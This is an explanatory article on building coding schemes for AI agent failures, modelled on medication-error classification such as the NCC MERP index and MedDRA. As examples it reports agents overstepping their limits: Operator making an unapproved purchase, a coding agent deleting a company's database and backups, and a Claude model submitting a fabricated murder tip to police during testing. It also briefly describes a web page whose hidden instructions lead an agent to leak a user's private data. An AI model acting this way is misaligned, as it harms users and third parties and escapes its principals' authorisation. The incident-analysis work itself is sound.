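# Coding AI Agent Failures by Cause, Severity and Preventability: Lessons from Medication Error Coding

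## What does it mean to code a failure, and why look at medication errors?

Coding an accident or error means assigning it to fixed categories by written rules, so that people can count similar events together. Hospitals and drug regulators have coded medication errors for decades, recording how much harm each one did, what contributed to it and whether it was preventable. Researchers, companies and public bodies have begun to code the failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf.

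In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 on his saved credit card without asking him, although OpenAI says it is supposed to seek confirmation before any purchase (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, The Washington Post, 2025).

Suppose a second organisation, say a bank that offers its customers a shopping agent, wants to count this event alongside its own. It would have to decide whether Fowler was harmed at all, since he did get eggs, and whether the loss was the full $31.43 or only the excess over a cheaper order. It would also have to decide whether the missing confirmation was the failure or its cause, and check that nobody had already counted the same event under another title. It could settle only some of this from the public record.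 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* has codes assigned by a program, which give the main cause as the AI, the timing as after deployment and the intent as "unintentional". It has no code for severity or preventability.

Companies' own labels are no easier to combine. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI flagged two newly disclosed incidents as "critical". The same month, Anthropic sorted incidents involving Claude into four groups, including submitting forms on websites and exploiting basic coding flaws, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026). Counts under these labels can't be meaningfully added together, because "critical" is a grade and "submitting forms" is a kind of action.

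### Agents, taxonomies and codebooks

Most current agents are language models with tools, such as a web browser, a coding environment or an account with money in it. The user states a goal, and the model produces an action. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, passes the action to a tool and returns the result to the model, which produces another action. This repeats until the run ends. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Agents vary a good deal in how autonomous they are, so *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree and looks at how much work a system does between one point of human involvement and the next.

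An agent failure is an event in which a deployed agent acts, or fails to act, contrary to what someone intended or authorised, and causes or could have caused harm. A taxonomy is the set of categories for such events and the relations between them. A taxonomy alone doesn't settle unclear cases, such as whether "unauthorised purchase" covers an agent that had permission to buy eggs and bought forty dozen. The codebook contains the definitions, decision rules and boundary examples that a coder uses to classify such cases. The coder is the person or program that assigns the categories; medical papers more often use "rater" or "reviewer".

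Codebooks often develop from cases that are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues started with short free-text descriptions of 200 incidents, grouped them into candidate categories, and rewrote the definitions when incidents fell between two categories. They separated cases with no timely intervention from cases where an intervention or a handoff to a human failed, because the people involved could have done different things in each. They ended up with 12 failure modes, which they applied to 695 incidents.

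Coding failures is different from listing what might go wrong. OWASP, a software security foundation, and MITRE, an American research organisation, both publish catalogues relevant to agents, but Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry* that these organise risks, vulnerabilities and attack techniques, not events that have come to light. Such catalogues help engineers design tests. Anyone counting real events also needs a rule for what makes one event and a way to record that a fact is unknown. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Without this step, a well-publicised failure would have been counted several times. They then mapped OWASP's categories onto their records and found that 36 of the 487 fell outside the scope of OWASP's list.

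### Error and harm

Most of medicine's vocabulary for errors and harm depends on separating whether someone made a mistake from whether someone got hurt, which people confuse in everyday speech.

The standard American definition of a medication error comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a group of professional associations, regulators and others. NCC MERP's *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (2020) defines it, in short, as a preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a medicine or to patient harm, so an error need not hurt anyone. An adverse drug event is an injury from the use of a medicine, whether or not anyone made an error. An adverse drug reaction is an adverse drug event caused by a dose that doctors normally use. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) defines a potential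 adverse drug event as an error that injured no one, either because somebody intercepted it or because the patient took the wrong dose and was fine.

The table shows the combinations. Most of the medical examples come from *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit*, and the penicillin case comes from NCC MERP. Of the agent examples, only the database deletion is a real event.

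| Combination | Medical example | Medical term | Agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with little potential for harm | An order for amoxicillin omits the route of administration | Medication error | An agent saves a report under the wrong file name |
| Error that could have harmed but did not | The pharmacy intercepts an order for an overdose | Potential adverse drug event, near miss | An agent tries to delete a live database and a permission check blocks it |
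| Error that harmed | A sedative overdose puts a patient in a coma | Preventable adverse drug event | An agent deletes a company's live database |
| Harm without error | A patient with no history of allergy reacts severely to penicillin | Non-preventable adverse drug event | An agent buys exactly what its user approved, and the goods prove faulty |

In the Moroccan study's scheme, every potential adverse drug event is a medication error, but many medication errors are too trivial to be potential adverse drug events. The bottom row involves no medication error, and its agent counterpart is not an agent failure because the agent did what its user authorised. A scheme that recorded only harm would include that row and omit the first two.

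In other cases, people could have reduced the harm but not entirely prevented it. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls such events ameliorable. Its example is a patient who receives too much heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. Laboratory tests show the overdose, but the clinicians fail to respond properly and the patient bleeds.

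These terms are less settled than the table suggests. The PSNet primer treats "adverse drug reaction" as another name for a non-preventable adverse drug event. NCC MERP defines the reaction by dose, and its own example of preventable harm is a normal dose given to a patient for whom the drug was contraindicated. That patient had an adverse drug reaction under the dose definition but not under the primer's. NCC MERP acknowledged "significant confusion" over the terms, and in 2015 it proposed referring only to preventable and non-preventable adverse drug events.

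"Near miss" is used even less consistently. It usually means an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because someone stopped it, as in PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*. A briefing from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reserves the term for events that never reached the patient. If a nurse hands a patient the wrong medicine and the patient notices and refuses it, the event is an incident under IHI's definition but a near miss under PSNet's. *Patient Safety of Perioperative Medication*, a review of drug errors around surgery, applies the term to errors with no potential for harm. Two hospitals with the same events could therefore publish quite different numbers of near misses.

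Agent failures will cause the same arguments. In the incident behind the Straits Times headline, a Claude model submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder through a public website in July 2026. Philadelphia police said that the tip was flagged as spam and never got to the centre that vets such information. This happened during an internal test, but a deployed agent could easily do the same. Whether it would be a near miss on IHI's definition depends on whether an event "reaches" a police department when the form arrives or when an officer reads it, and a codebook would have to specify which.

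### Three axes: severity, cause, preventability

Severity is how bad the harm was. A skipped dose of a non-critical drug ranks low and a coma ranks high. NCC MERP's 1996 index sorts errors into nine categories by outcome. Among agent failures, the eggs belong near the bottom, and the case of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, belongs much higher. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the loss of the database and all its backups, followed by a 30-hour outage. But the company recovered its data two days later, according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*. A coder might therefore have recorded permanent data loss during the outage but a long interruption the following week.

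Potential severity, meaning how bad the harm could plausibly have been, needs a separate entry. For example, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found 178 failures in an AI system that reviews patients' medicines. A clinician graded each failure on a World Health Organization harm scale, based on what would probably have happened if staff had followed the system's advice without checking it.

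Cause is harder to code because an event rarely has only one. Coders usually separate the failure from its contributing factors, the conditions that made it more likely. If a doctor writes "5.0 mg" and a nurse reads it as 50 mg, the tenfold dose is the failure and the needless zero after the decimal point is a contributing factor. NCC MERP has long warned against writing that zero. For agents, Ezell and colleagues describe a web page whose hidden instructions cause an agent to send a user's private information to a third party. They class the malicious text as a contextual factor and the weak filtering of inputs as a system factor. These two factors call for different repairs, often by different people.

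To call an event preventable is to judge that it would not have happened if a specified practice or safeguard had been in place. A severe reaction to penicillin is preventable if the patient's notes record the allergy, but not, on present knowledge, if the patient has no history of allergy. When Operator bought the eggs, OpenAI already had a confirmation step meant to prevent such purchases, and it told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. Coding the purchase as "preventable" is therefore of little use unless the coder names the safeguard, such as a request that the agent is supposed to send or a lock on the card that the agent cannot open.

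### How far two coders agree

If two coders read the same reports and assign different codes, the totals depend partly on who did the coding. The simplest check is the percentage of events on which they agree, but this overstates how reliable the coding is, because two people who each answer "preventable" most of the time will often agree by chance.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is a measure of agreement with the luck taken out:

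kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance. For example, two coders might each judge whether 100 events were preventable.

| | Coder B: preventable | Coder B: not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: preventable | 60 | 10 | 70 |
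| Coder A: not preventable | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 events, so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each coder kept the same overall proportions but assigned the answers at random. Both would say "preventable" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of cases and "not preventable" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, for a total of 0.60. Kappa is the agreement the coders reached above chance divided by the maximum possible above chance, or (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

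Coder A reports 70 preventable events and coder B reports 75. A reader who saw only those totals would think the coding was consistent, but the coders disagreed about one event in four. That may not matter to someone who wants a rough share for the whole collection, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to pull out the preventable events and study them, since only 60 of the 100 events would appear on both coders' lists.

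The usual verbal labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". The example is "fair" on this scale, though Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions arbitrary. Kappa can also mislead when nearly all events fall into one category.

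A kappa measures agreement on one decision by one set of coders. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently screened 50 candidate incidents for inclusion and reached a kappa of 0.85, which is high but doesn't show how well they would have agreed on severity. The coders must also work without seeing each other's answers. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a second person checked all 487 records with the existing labels in view. Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic for that reason, since a reviewer who sees a plausible label will tend to keep it.

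### Why medication errors

Aviation, like medicine, has a long record of this kind, and Ezell and colleagues draw on the human-factors methods that developed around it. Medication errors have particular features that make them worth a close look.

Medication errors and agent failures both tend to have several causes. A prescription passes from the prescriber to whoever transcribes it, then to the pharmacist, then to the nurse or patient, with software involved at several points. According to the PSNet primer, analysis of serious medication errors invariably finds flaws in the system that let an individual's slip reach the patient. Kumar and colleagues similarly describe agent failures as model behaviour combined with credentials, tool access and untrusted content. In both fields, a form that allowed only one cause would leave out most of what happened.

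Another reason to look at medication errors is that most do no harm. In a study that *Patient Safety of Perioperative Medication* summarises, Nanji and colleagues found 153 preventable events around surgery, of which 51, a third, injured the patient. Hospitals have had to work out what to do with the harmless errors, which are numerous and informative but easy to leave unreported. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and only 81 of them involved realised harm. The similarity is partly due to how the records were collected, because many of the harmless ones are researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which have no close equivalent on a hospital ward.

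Ezell and colleagues note that current AI incident databases are voluntary, and so usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. American medicine has also relied heavily on voluntary reports from professionals, and has had time to learn their limits. In 2002 NCC MERP declared that using error rates to compare health care organisations was of no value, because the organisations differ so much in culture, patients, definitions and ways of detecting errors.

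Most usefully, medical researchers have measured how consistently they code events. Two reviewers commonly classify events separately before comparing notes, as a physician and a pharmacist did in the Moroccan study, and published studies report how often such pairs agree about severity, cause and preventability. There is little equivalent evidence for agent failures.

The comparison is imperfect. A dose is a natural unit to count, and the steps from prescription to patient vary little between wards. An agent's task may take ten seconds or a day, and it has no standard sequence of steps. An agent can also harm people who have never used it, as Wang and colleagues found in some incidents.

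## How is a medication error reported and coded?

A medication error that injures a patient usually goes through two coding systems. The hospital records what went wrong and how the patient fared, so that it can improve its own practice. A drug company or regulator then codes the case again, in a different vocabulary, for a database of suspected reactions to medicines. Companies and regulators mainly want to know whether the medicine, its label or its name needs to change.

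In an invented case, a colleague interrupts a hospital doctor who is writing an order for amlodipine, a medicine for high blood pressure. The doctor means to prescribe 5 mg but writes 50 mg. A nurse gives the dose. By midday the patient is dizzy and her blood pressure has fallen, so the staff give her fluids through a drip, and she recovers by evening. A pharmacist checking her chart finds the mistake and corrects the order before the next day's dose.

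### The ward report

The pharmacist fills in an incident form in the hospital's reporting software, which has a box for a free-text account and a set of menus. The menus are hard to fill in here because the doctor made a prescribing error and the nurse, following the order, gave the wrong dose. If the form allows only one incident type, the pharmacist has to choose which of the two to record.

*Datix CIMS Medication Safety Guidance* (2019), the Western Australian Patient Safety Surveillance Unit's instructions for the Datix reporting software, discusses a case like this. The prescriber's mistake was the root cause, but the patient received the medicine, so there was an administration error too. Reporters also confuse administration with dispensing. In one example, staff wrongly filed a missed 10 pm antibiotic dose under "Dispensing Process".

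Some forms list what each category includes and excludes. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's form for medication events that killed or seriously injured someone puts overdoses, underdoses and extra doses under "incorrect dose" and puts omitted medicines in a different category. Without that exclusion, one reporter could enter a missed dose as an omission and another as an underdose of 100%.

### The NCC MERP index

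The hospital next grades the outcome, often after a pharmacist or medication safety officer has reviewed the report. Many hospitals use the NCC MERP index. NCC MERP decided in 1996 that hospitals needed a standard way to categorise errors. It cites as its reference a severity-graded reporting programme that Hartwig, Denger and Schneider described in 1991.

The index has nine categories. The table paraphrases the current version (NCC MERP, 2022) and shows what would have put the amlodipine error in each category.

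| Category | Definition | The amlodipine case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The ordering software accepts 50 mg without a warning |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The pharmacist cancels the order before the nurse gives a dose |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | The patient takes 50 mg and feels fine, and nobody notices until she has gone home |
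| D | Reached the patient and required monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | Nurses check her blood pressure all day and it stays normal |
| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | Her blood pressure falls and she needs fluids |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or a longer one | She stays two extra days |
| G | Permanent harm | The low blood pressure permanently damages her kidneys |
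| H | Required intervention to sustain life | Her heart stops and staff resuscitate her |
| I | Death | She dies, and the overdose may have contributed |

Category A counts as "no error", B to D as error without harm, E to H as error with harm, and I as death. A coder can assign E, F, G or I if the error "may have contributed to" the outcome, and doesn't have to prove, for example, that an overdose caused a patient's kidney damage.

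Several of these categories depend on the definitions of harm, monitoring and intervention. Harm is impairment of the body's structure or of its physical, emotional or psychological function, or pain resulting from that impairment. Monitoring means observing or recording relevant physiological or psychological signs. Intervention may include a change in therapy or active medical or surgical treatment. Intervention necessary to sustain life is defined separately and covers support for the heart and breathing, such as CPR or a breathing tube.

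The definition of intervention is broad enough to blur the line between C and D. Suppose the patient had felt fine and the pharmacist had corrected the order that afternoon. A coder could choose D because the correction changed her therapy to prevent harm from a second dose, or just as reasonably choose C because she needed nothing for the dose she took. Any error that staff catch partway through a course of treatment raises the same question.

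To help coders, the Council published a flow chart of yes/no questions, NCC MERP (2001). The first few go like this:

1. Did an actual error occur? If not, the category is A.
2. Did the error reach the patient? If not, B. An omission, such as a missed dose, always counts as reaching the patient.
3. Did it contribute to or result in the patient's death? If so, I.
4. Did it harm the patient? If not, the coder asks whether she needed extra monitoring or an intervention to prevent harm. If she did, the category is D, and otherwise C.

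If a patient was harmed, the category then depends on whether the harm was temporary or permanent, whether she had to be hospitalized or kept in hospital longer, and whether she needed an intervention to sustain life. The amlodipine patient's harm was temporary and she went home on time, so her case is category E.

The flow chart and the definitions don't fully match. Category E requires an intervention, but the flow chart has no question about whether a patient with temporary harm received ordinary treatment. A patient who was dizzy for an hour and recovered without fluids would still be coded E, although she does not meet E's definition. She doesn't fit D either, because D is for patients who were not harmed. A hospital that sees many such cases needs a local rule. Coders still apply the index with reasonable consistency, and *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying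 medication errors* reports an overall kappa of 0.61.

The Council has revised the index at least twice. According to the Council's 25-year history (Gallagher and Melnyk, 2020), the 2001 revision kept the nine lettered categories but clarified the wording of each, added the phrase "may have contributed to", and widened the definition of harm to include pain, which hospitals were then beginning to check routinely as a "fifth" vital sign. The latest revision, from October 2022, still has nine categories and uses the same definitions of harm, monitoring and intervention, word for word, as the 2001 flow chart.

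### The longer taxonomy

An E on its own gives no clue whether the patient got the wrong drug, the wrong dose or somebody else's tablets. For that the Council has a separate Taxonomy of Medication Errors, which it released in 1999 after three years' work. It has eight parts, each with many fields, and *Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy* by Brixey, Johnson and Zhang (2002) describes what goes in each. The amlodipine error might look like this:

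| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient information | Age, sex and similar details |
| Medication error event | Date, time, type of ward, free-text description |
| Patient outcome | Low blood pressure, treated, recovered the same day |
| Product information | Amlodipine: 5 mg intended, 50 mg given |
| Personnel involved | Doctor made the error, nurse carried it forward, pharmacist discovered it |
| Type of error | Improper dose |
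| Cause | Human factors: performance deficit |
| Contributing factors | Interruption while writing the order |

The "personnel" part helps with the pharmacist's problem on the ward because it separately lists who made the initial error and who perpetuated it. A record can therefore show that a mistake began at prescribing and continued into administration.

The taxonomy is weak at coding causes. "Performance deficit" means roughly that someone who should have been able to do the task did it badly, which is true of the doctor but does little to help prevent the next case. Brixey and colleagues found this problem when they applied the taxonomy to 71 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about infusion pumps, which deliver a drug at a set rate. All 71 attributed the event to user error. The researchers could code a human-factors cause in only 36, and every one of those was "performance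 deficit". The free text was more informative, with eleven reports describing problems with programming the pump and two acknowledging that the pump's design could have contributed.

Some of this was due to the FDA's form rather than the taxonomy. The form had no questions about human factors, and coders can't recover unrecorded facts by using a finer set of causes. In the preamble to the taxonomy, NCC MERP (1998) tells users to categorise whatever information they have, even if much is missing. It also states that the taxonomy is not all-inclusive and is not meant to assess blame.

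Other countries have borrowed from both schemes. Gallagher and Melnyk report that Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have used parts of NCC MERP's work in their national systems. The Egyptian Drug Authority (2025) took its severity and cause codes from NCC MERP.

### MedDRA, the regulators' dictionary

Because the overdose made the patient ill, the case also concerns the people who monitor medicines. They use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a vocabulary that includes terms for symptoms, diagnoses, surgical procedures and medication errors.

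Before MedDRA, regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan each used different terminologies, and many companies modified these or wrote their own, according to MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024). A company might code a drug's side effects in one terminology during clinical trials and in another once the drug was on sale. Converting between them took time and could lose or distort data. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, took up the problem in 1994 and approved a usable version of MedDRA in 1997. Gallagher and Melnyk note that the FDA based MedDRA's medication error terms on the NCC MERP taxonomy.

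MedDRA has five levels. The table shows where the doctor's mistake belongs in the hierarchy that *Preview of New MedDRA Hierarchy for Medication Errors* (Harrison, 2016) set out for version 20.0.

| Level | The doctor's mistake |
|---|---|
| System Organ Class | Injury, poisoning and procedural complications |
| High Level Group Term | Medication errors and other product use errors and issues |
| High Level Term | Product prescribing errors and issues |
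| Preferred Term | Drug prescribing error |
| Lowest Level Term | Drug prescribing error |

A coder chooses only the Lowest Level Term. Each Lowest Level Term belongs to exactly one Preferred Term, and the software fills in the levels above. The lowest level deliberately includes many near-duplicates so that coders can find something close to what the reporter wrote. For example, "Joint inflammation" is listed under "Arthritis", and both the British and American spellings of diarrhoea have entries. The Preferred Term groups these variants into one medical concept that people can count.

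A Preferred Term can belong to several of the 27 System Organ Classes. An eye infection, for example, is relevant to people studying either infections or eyes. Each Preferred Term has one primary class so that a case isn't counted twice in a grand total.

MedDRA MSSO leaves words like "mild" and "severe" out of the dictionary unless they are part of a condition's identity. The hospital's severity rating of E therefore has no equivalent MedDRA term, and severity has to go in another part of the record, where regulators separate "serious" reactions from the rest. Serious reactions include those that kill, threaten life or lead to a hospital stay.

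### Rules for coding an error in MedDRA

In 2015, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a good practice guide on recording and coding medication errors. Its central rule is that coders "should only code what can be read in the report". They must not infer a medication error unless the person who reported the case clearly describes one. If a report reads "patient took 50 mg of amlodipine and fainted", coders can code an overdose and fainting but not an error, because the patient might have taken the extra tablets deliberately.

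This rule keeps coders' guesses out of the count, but it also leaves out real errors that reporters described badly. EMA softens it by asking companies and regulators to try to follow up ambiguous reports. If they disagree with the reporter's diagnosis, they can also enter their own in a separate field, leaving the original in place. The same rule would suit AI agents. Coders could not apply the code "unauthorised purchase" to a large bill from a shopping agent unless somebody had reported that the user didn't approve the purchase.

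When several things went wrong, the coder records the stage at which the error first occurred, any later error that reached the patient, and the clinical consequences. For the amlodipine case, the coder would probably choose "Drug prescribing error", "Incorrect dose administered", "Accidental overdose", and terms for the dizziness and low blood pressure. The overdose needs its own code because MedDRA distinguishes it from an error: an overdose is any dose above the maximum *recommended* dose, whatever the doctor intended. Fifty milligrams of amlodipine is far above the usual maximum of 10 mg a day. If a medicine has a wide dose range, a tenfold mistake could stay under the maximum, which would make it an incorrect dose but not an overdose.

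Intention also decides some codes. Suppose a patient receives a medicine that she should not have had because of another illness. EMA distinguishes three cases:

- The prescriber didn't know that the medicine's official information warns against this use. The code is "Contraindicated drug administered".
- The prescriber didn't know that the patient had the illness. The code is "Labelled drug disease interaction medication error".
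- The prescriber knew and went ahead anyway. This is off-label use, and not a medication error at all.

The patient swallows the same tablet in each case and may suffer the same harm, but a report may well omit what the prescriber knew. If a coder can't establish whether an act was intentional, EMA suggests a more general term from a group called "product use issues". EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, objected in its comments on the guidance that these terms were vague, and wanted clear limits on how much coders should interpret. Brennan (2017) reported in *ICH Working Group to Provide More Detailed Guidance* that ICH was planning more examples and answers to common questions, with medication errors among the topics.

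### Which errors reach the national database

EMA's *Medication errors* explains that companies and national regulators in the European Union must report adverse reactions, including those that result from errors, to the EU's EudraVigilance database. "Adverse reaction" is broader here than in the American usage described earlier, where it meant harm from a normal dose.

The table follows the amlodipine case from the ward to the database.

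| Step | Who assigns the code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ward form | The pharmacist who reports it | Incident type from the hospital's own list, such as "prescribing" |
| Hospital review | Medication safety officer | NCC MERP category E; improper dose; performance deficit |
| Report to the regulator | Coder at the company or regulator | Lowest Level Terms for the errors, the overdose and the symptoms |
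| Report to the regulator | Software | The higher MedDRA levels |
| Report to the regulator | Company or regulator | Serious or non-serious reaction |

EMA does not require health professionals or patients to use MedDRA. In Australia, the national medicines regulator, the TGA, says each report is given MedDRA terms before it enters the national database.

If the patient's blood pressure had stayed normal, the case would have stopped at the second row. A valid report to the regulator needs an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect medicine and at least one suspected reaction. Category D errors and intercepted errors involve no reaction, so they do not go to EudraVigilance as individual cases. If the company hears of them, it should record them and summarise any pattern in its periodic safety reports. EMA considers it good practice for national regulators to keep records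 of them too. Still, anyone who searched EudraVigilance for tenfold amlodipine errors would find mostly patients who fell ill, and would have to look in hospital or national patient-safety systems for those who were unharmed.

A harmful error can also be reported twice. The hospital might tell a national patient-safety body, which passes the case to the regulator, while the doctor separately tells the manufacturer. Each report carries a worldwide case identifier that helps analysts reconcile duplicates, but independent reports of the same event start with different identifiers, so someone has to notice that they describe the same event.

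### National and international incident systems

Regulators had a shared vocabulary in MedDRA, but hospitals had nothing comparable for incidents in general. The EMA noted in 2015 that the EU's national patient-safety systems had no commonly agreed terminology.

In 2005, the US Congress passed a law that let hospitals share incident reports in confidence with specialist patient safety organisations. Those organisations could not combine reports if every hospital used its own form, so in 2008 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality began publishing standard questions and definitions called the Common Formats. They cover incidents, near misses and unsafe conditions. They include the same general questions for every event, including how much harm it did, and an extra set for medication events.

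Countries used the same words for different things, and the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to fix this with its 2009 Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety. The framework sorts information into ten broad classes, such as incident type, patient outcome, contributing factors and how the incident was detected. It defines a patient safety incident as any event or circumstance that caused, or could have caused, unnecessary harm to a patient. It is more a set of shared concepts than a list of codes ready for use on a ward, and WHO later developed a shorter "minimal information model" for reporting.

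Organisations can classify the same observation differently even when they share a definition. If a pharmacist notices that two medicines have confusingly similar names but nobody has mixed them up, this is not an incident in WHO's sense according to EMA, because nothing has occurred. But WHO's definition includes a "circumstance" that could have led to harm, and NCC MERP's index has a separate category, A, for such observations. A general scheme may also suit medicines less well than a specialised one. Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia (2012) found the NCC MERP taxonomy more reliable for medication errors than the generic Patient Safety Event Taxonomy.

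England's National Reporting and Learning System, which began in 2003, collected incident reports from hospitals' own software and graded harm from "none" to "death". It suited hospitals better than general practices and pharmacies, and staff had to enter the most serious incidents in a second system as well. NHS England began moving organisations to a successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, in 2021 and closed the old system in 2024. The new service is meant to take all these reports in one place and to be easier to use outside hospitals. It also grades physical and psychological harm separately, which improves the record but means that counts of "moderate harm" from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

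### Who changes the standards, and what happens to old records

NCC MERP maintains its index and taxonomy by committee. In 2020 it had 24 member organisations, a patient representative, two individual members and a working group on the taxonomy. A hospital may reproduce the taxonomy for internal, non-commercial use if it does not alter the text. Anyone else needs permission, and the Council prefers that people use all of it. These rules discourage local variants, which would soon make records hard to combine.

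However, a weakness of the Council's letters is that their meaning changed in 2001. Before then, a coder could reasonably have put an error that caused only pain in category C or D, but afterwards pain counted as harm, so the error belonged in E or higher. A database that stores "D" without the edition of the index would mix the two meanings, and the number of harmful errors might seem to rise in 2001 for no clinical reason.

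MedDRA has a more elaborate system for managing changes. ICH appointed the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO) to run the dictionary, and users send change requests to the MSSO. A new version comes out every six months, and the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated March 2026) advises everyone who exchanges reports to coordinate the date they switch. Each version comes with a summary of changes. For example, MedDRA MSSO's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) gives the net change in the number of terms for each System Organ Class.

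MSSO almost never deletes a term. If a Lowest Level Term is vague, outdated or misspelled, MSSO marks it "non-current". Coders should stop using it, but old records that contain it remain searchable. One such term is "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea", which came from an older vocabulary. Because a Lowest Level Term can have only one parent, MSSO placed it under "Vomiting", so a search for the Preferred Term for diarrhoea will miss the cases coded with it.

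Each term also has an eight-digit code whose digits carry no meaning. MSSO can therefore move a term to another part of the hierarchy without changing its code. This keeps old records usable, but the total for a group of terms can change when terms move in or out of it, as happened with medication errors in 2017.

Harrison, then MSSO's chief medical officer, illustrated the change with a report of a prescribing error that led to a child receiving a drug meant only for adults. The coder would choose two terms, one for the prescribing error and one for giving an adult product to a child. In version 19.0 the first term belonged to the group "Medication errors" and the second to "Product use issues". Separating the groups required a distinction that many reports didn't support, because terms in the second group could describe an error, misuse or a deliberate off-label prescription. MSSO proposed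 merging the groups and invited users to comment between July and September 2016. Most comments were favourable, and MSSO merged the groups in version 20.0 in March 2017.

Both terms now fall in the same group, so the same search of the same old records would return a larger number after the upgrade, even with no new errors. Harrison acknowledged that the broader group would be "noisy" for anyone who wanted only true errors. They can instead use a Standardised MedDRA Query, which Harrison compared to a hashtag. It is a fixed list of relevant terms from anywhere in the hierarchy.

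When MSSO adds a more precise term, existing records keep the broader one until someone rereads the original report and recodes it. This is possible only if the database has kept the reporter's own words.

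## What do existing schemes record about AI agent failures?

Several groups have built schemes for their own purposes, but AI agent failures have no shared dictionary like MedDRA. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD collect AI events that have become public, whether or not an agent was involved. Microsoft and OWASP list ways an agent could fail, mainly for engineers and security staff. In 2026 two research teams coded public events that involved agents, and three US agencies defined the events that AI developers should prepare for.

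### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of news stories, court filings and other documents about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a document, and editors group documents about the same event into one incident. AIID had 759 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), and 1,505 when Wang and colleagues copied it in June 2026.

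*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly helped to cause harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They treat a lawsuit over an event already in the database as a further report on the same incident. They normally class a weakness that nobody has exploited as an "issue", which they keep separate from incidents.

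The harm has to go beyond ordinary inconvenience. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a chatbot outage usually doesn't, however many people complain. The editors do not grade harm above that threshold, so Operator's egg purchase and the loss of PocketOS's database each count as one incident.

AIID defines near harm more narrowly than hospitals do, because it requires that something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. For the same reason, AIID would probably exclude a case where a permission check stopped an agent from deleting a live database. A hospital would record the equivalent event, an overdose caught by the pharmacy's routine check, as category B on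 the NCC MERP index. AIID's rule keeps a public archive from filling up with blocked actions, but a company needs to count them to know how heavily it relies on its permission checks.

Editors can tag an incident with "AI agent systems" if the evidence shows that the system carried out several consequential steps through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Neither the system's access to tools nor the product's marketing is enough. The tag helps people find agent failures but doesn't record how closely anyone was supervising the agent. Editors don't have to add missing system tags when they revise an old record, and they avoid using "unknown" as a tag. An empty field may therefore mean that the sources didn't give enough information or that nobody has checked.

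### CSET's harm codes and the GMF cause codes

AIID relies on outside groups for finer classification. These groups contribute optional taxonomies and are responsible for them. The two most prominent taxonomies cover harm and technical causes.

The harm taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET applied its first edition to about 100 incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, that edition had five grades of severity from "negligible" to "critical", three levels of autonomy, and three types of cause: the system didn't do what its designer or operator really wanted, it couldn't handle its surroundings or inputs, or nobody could adequately monitor or control it.

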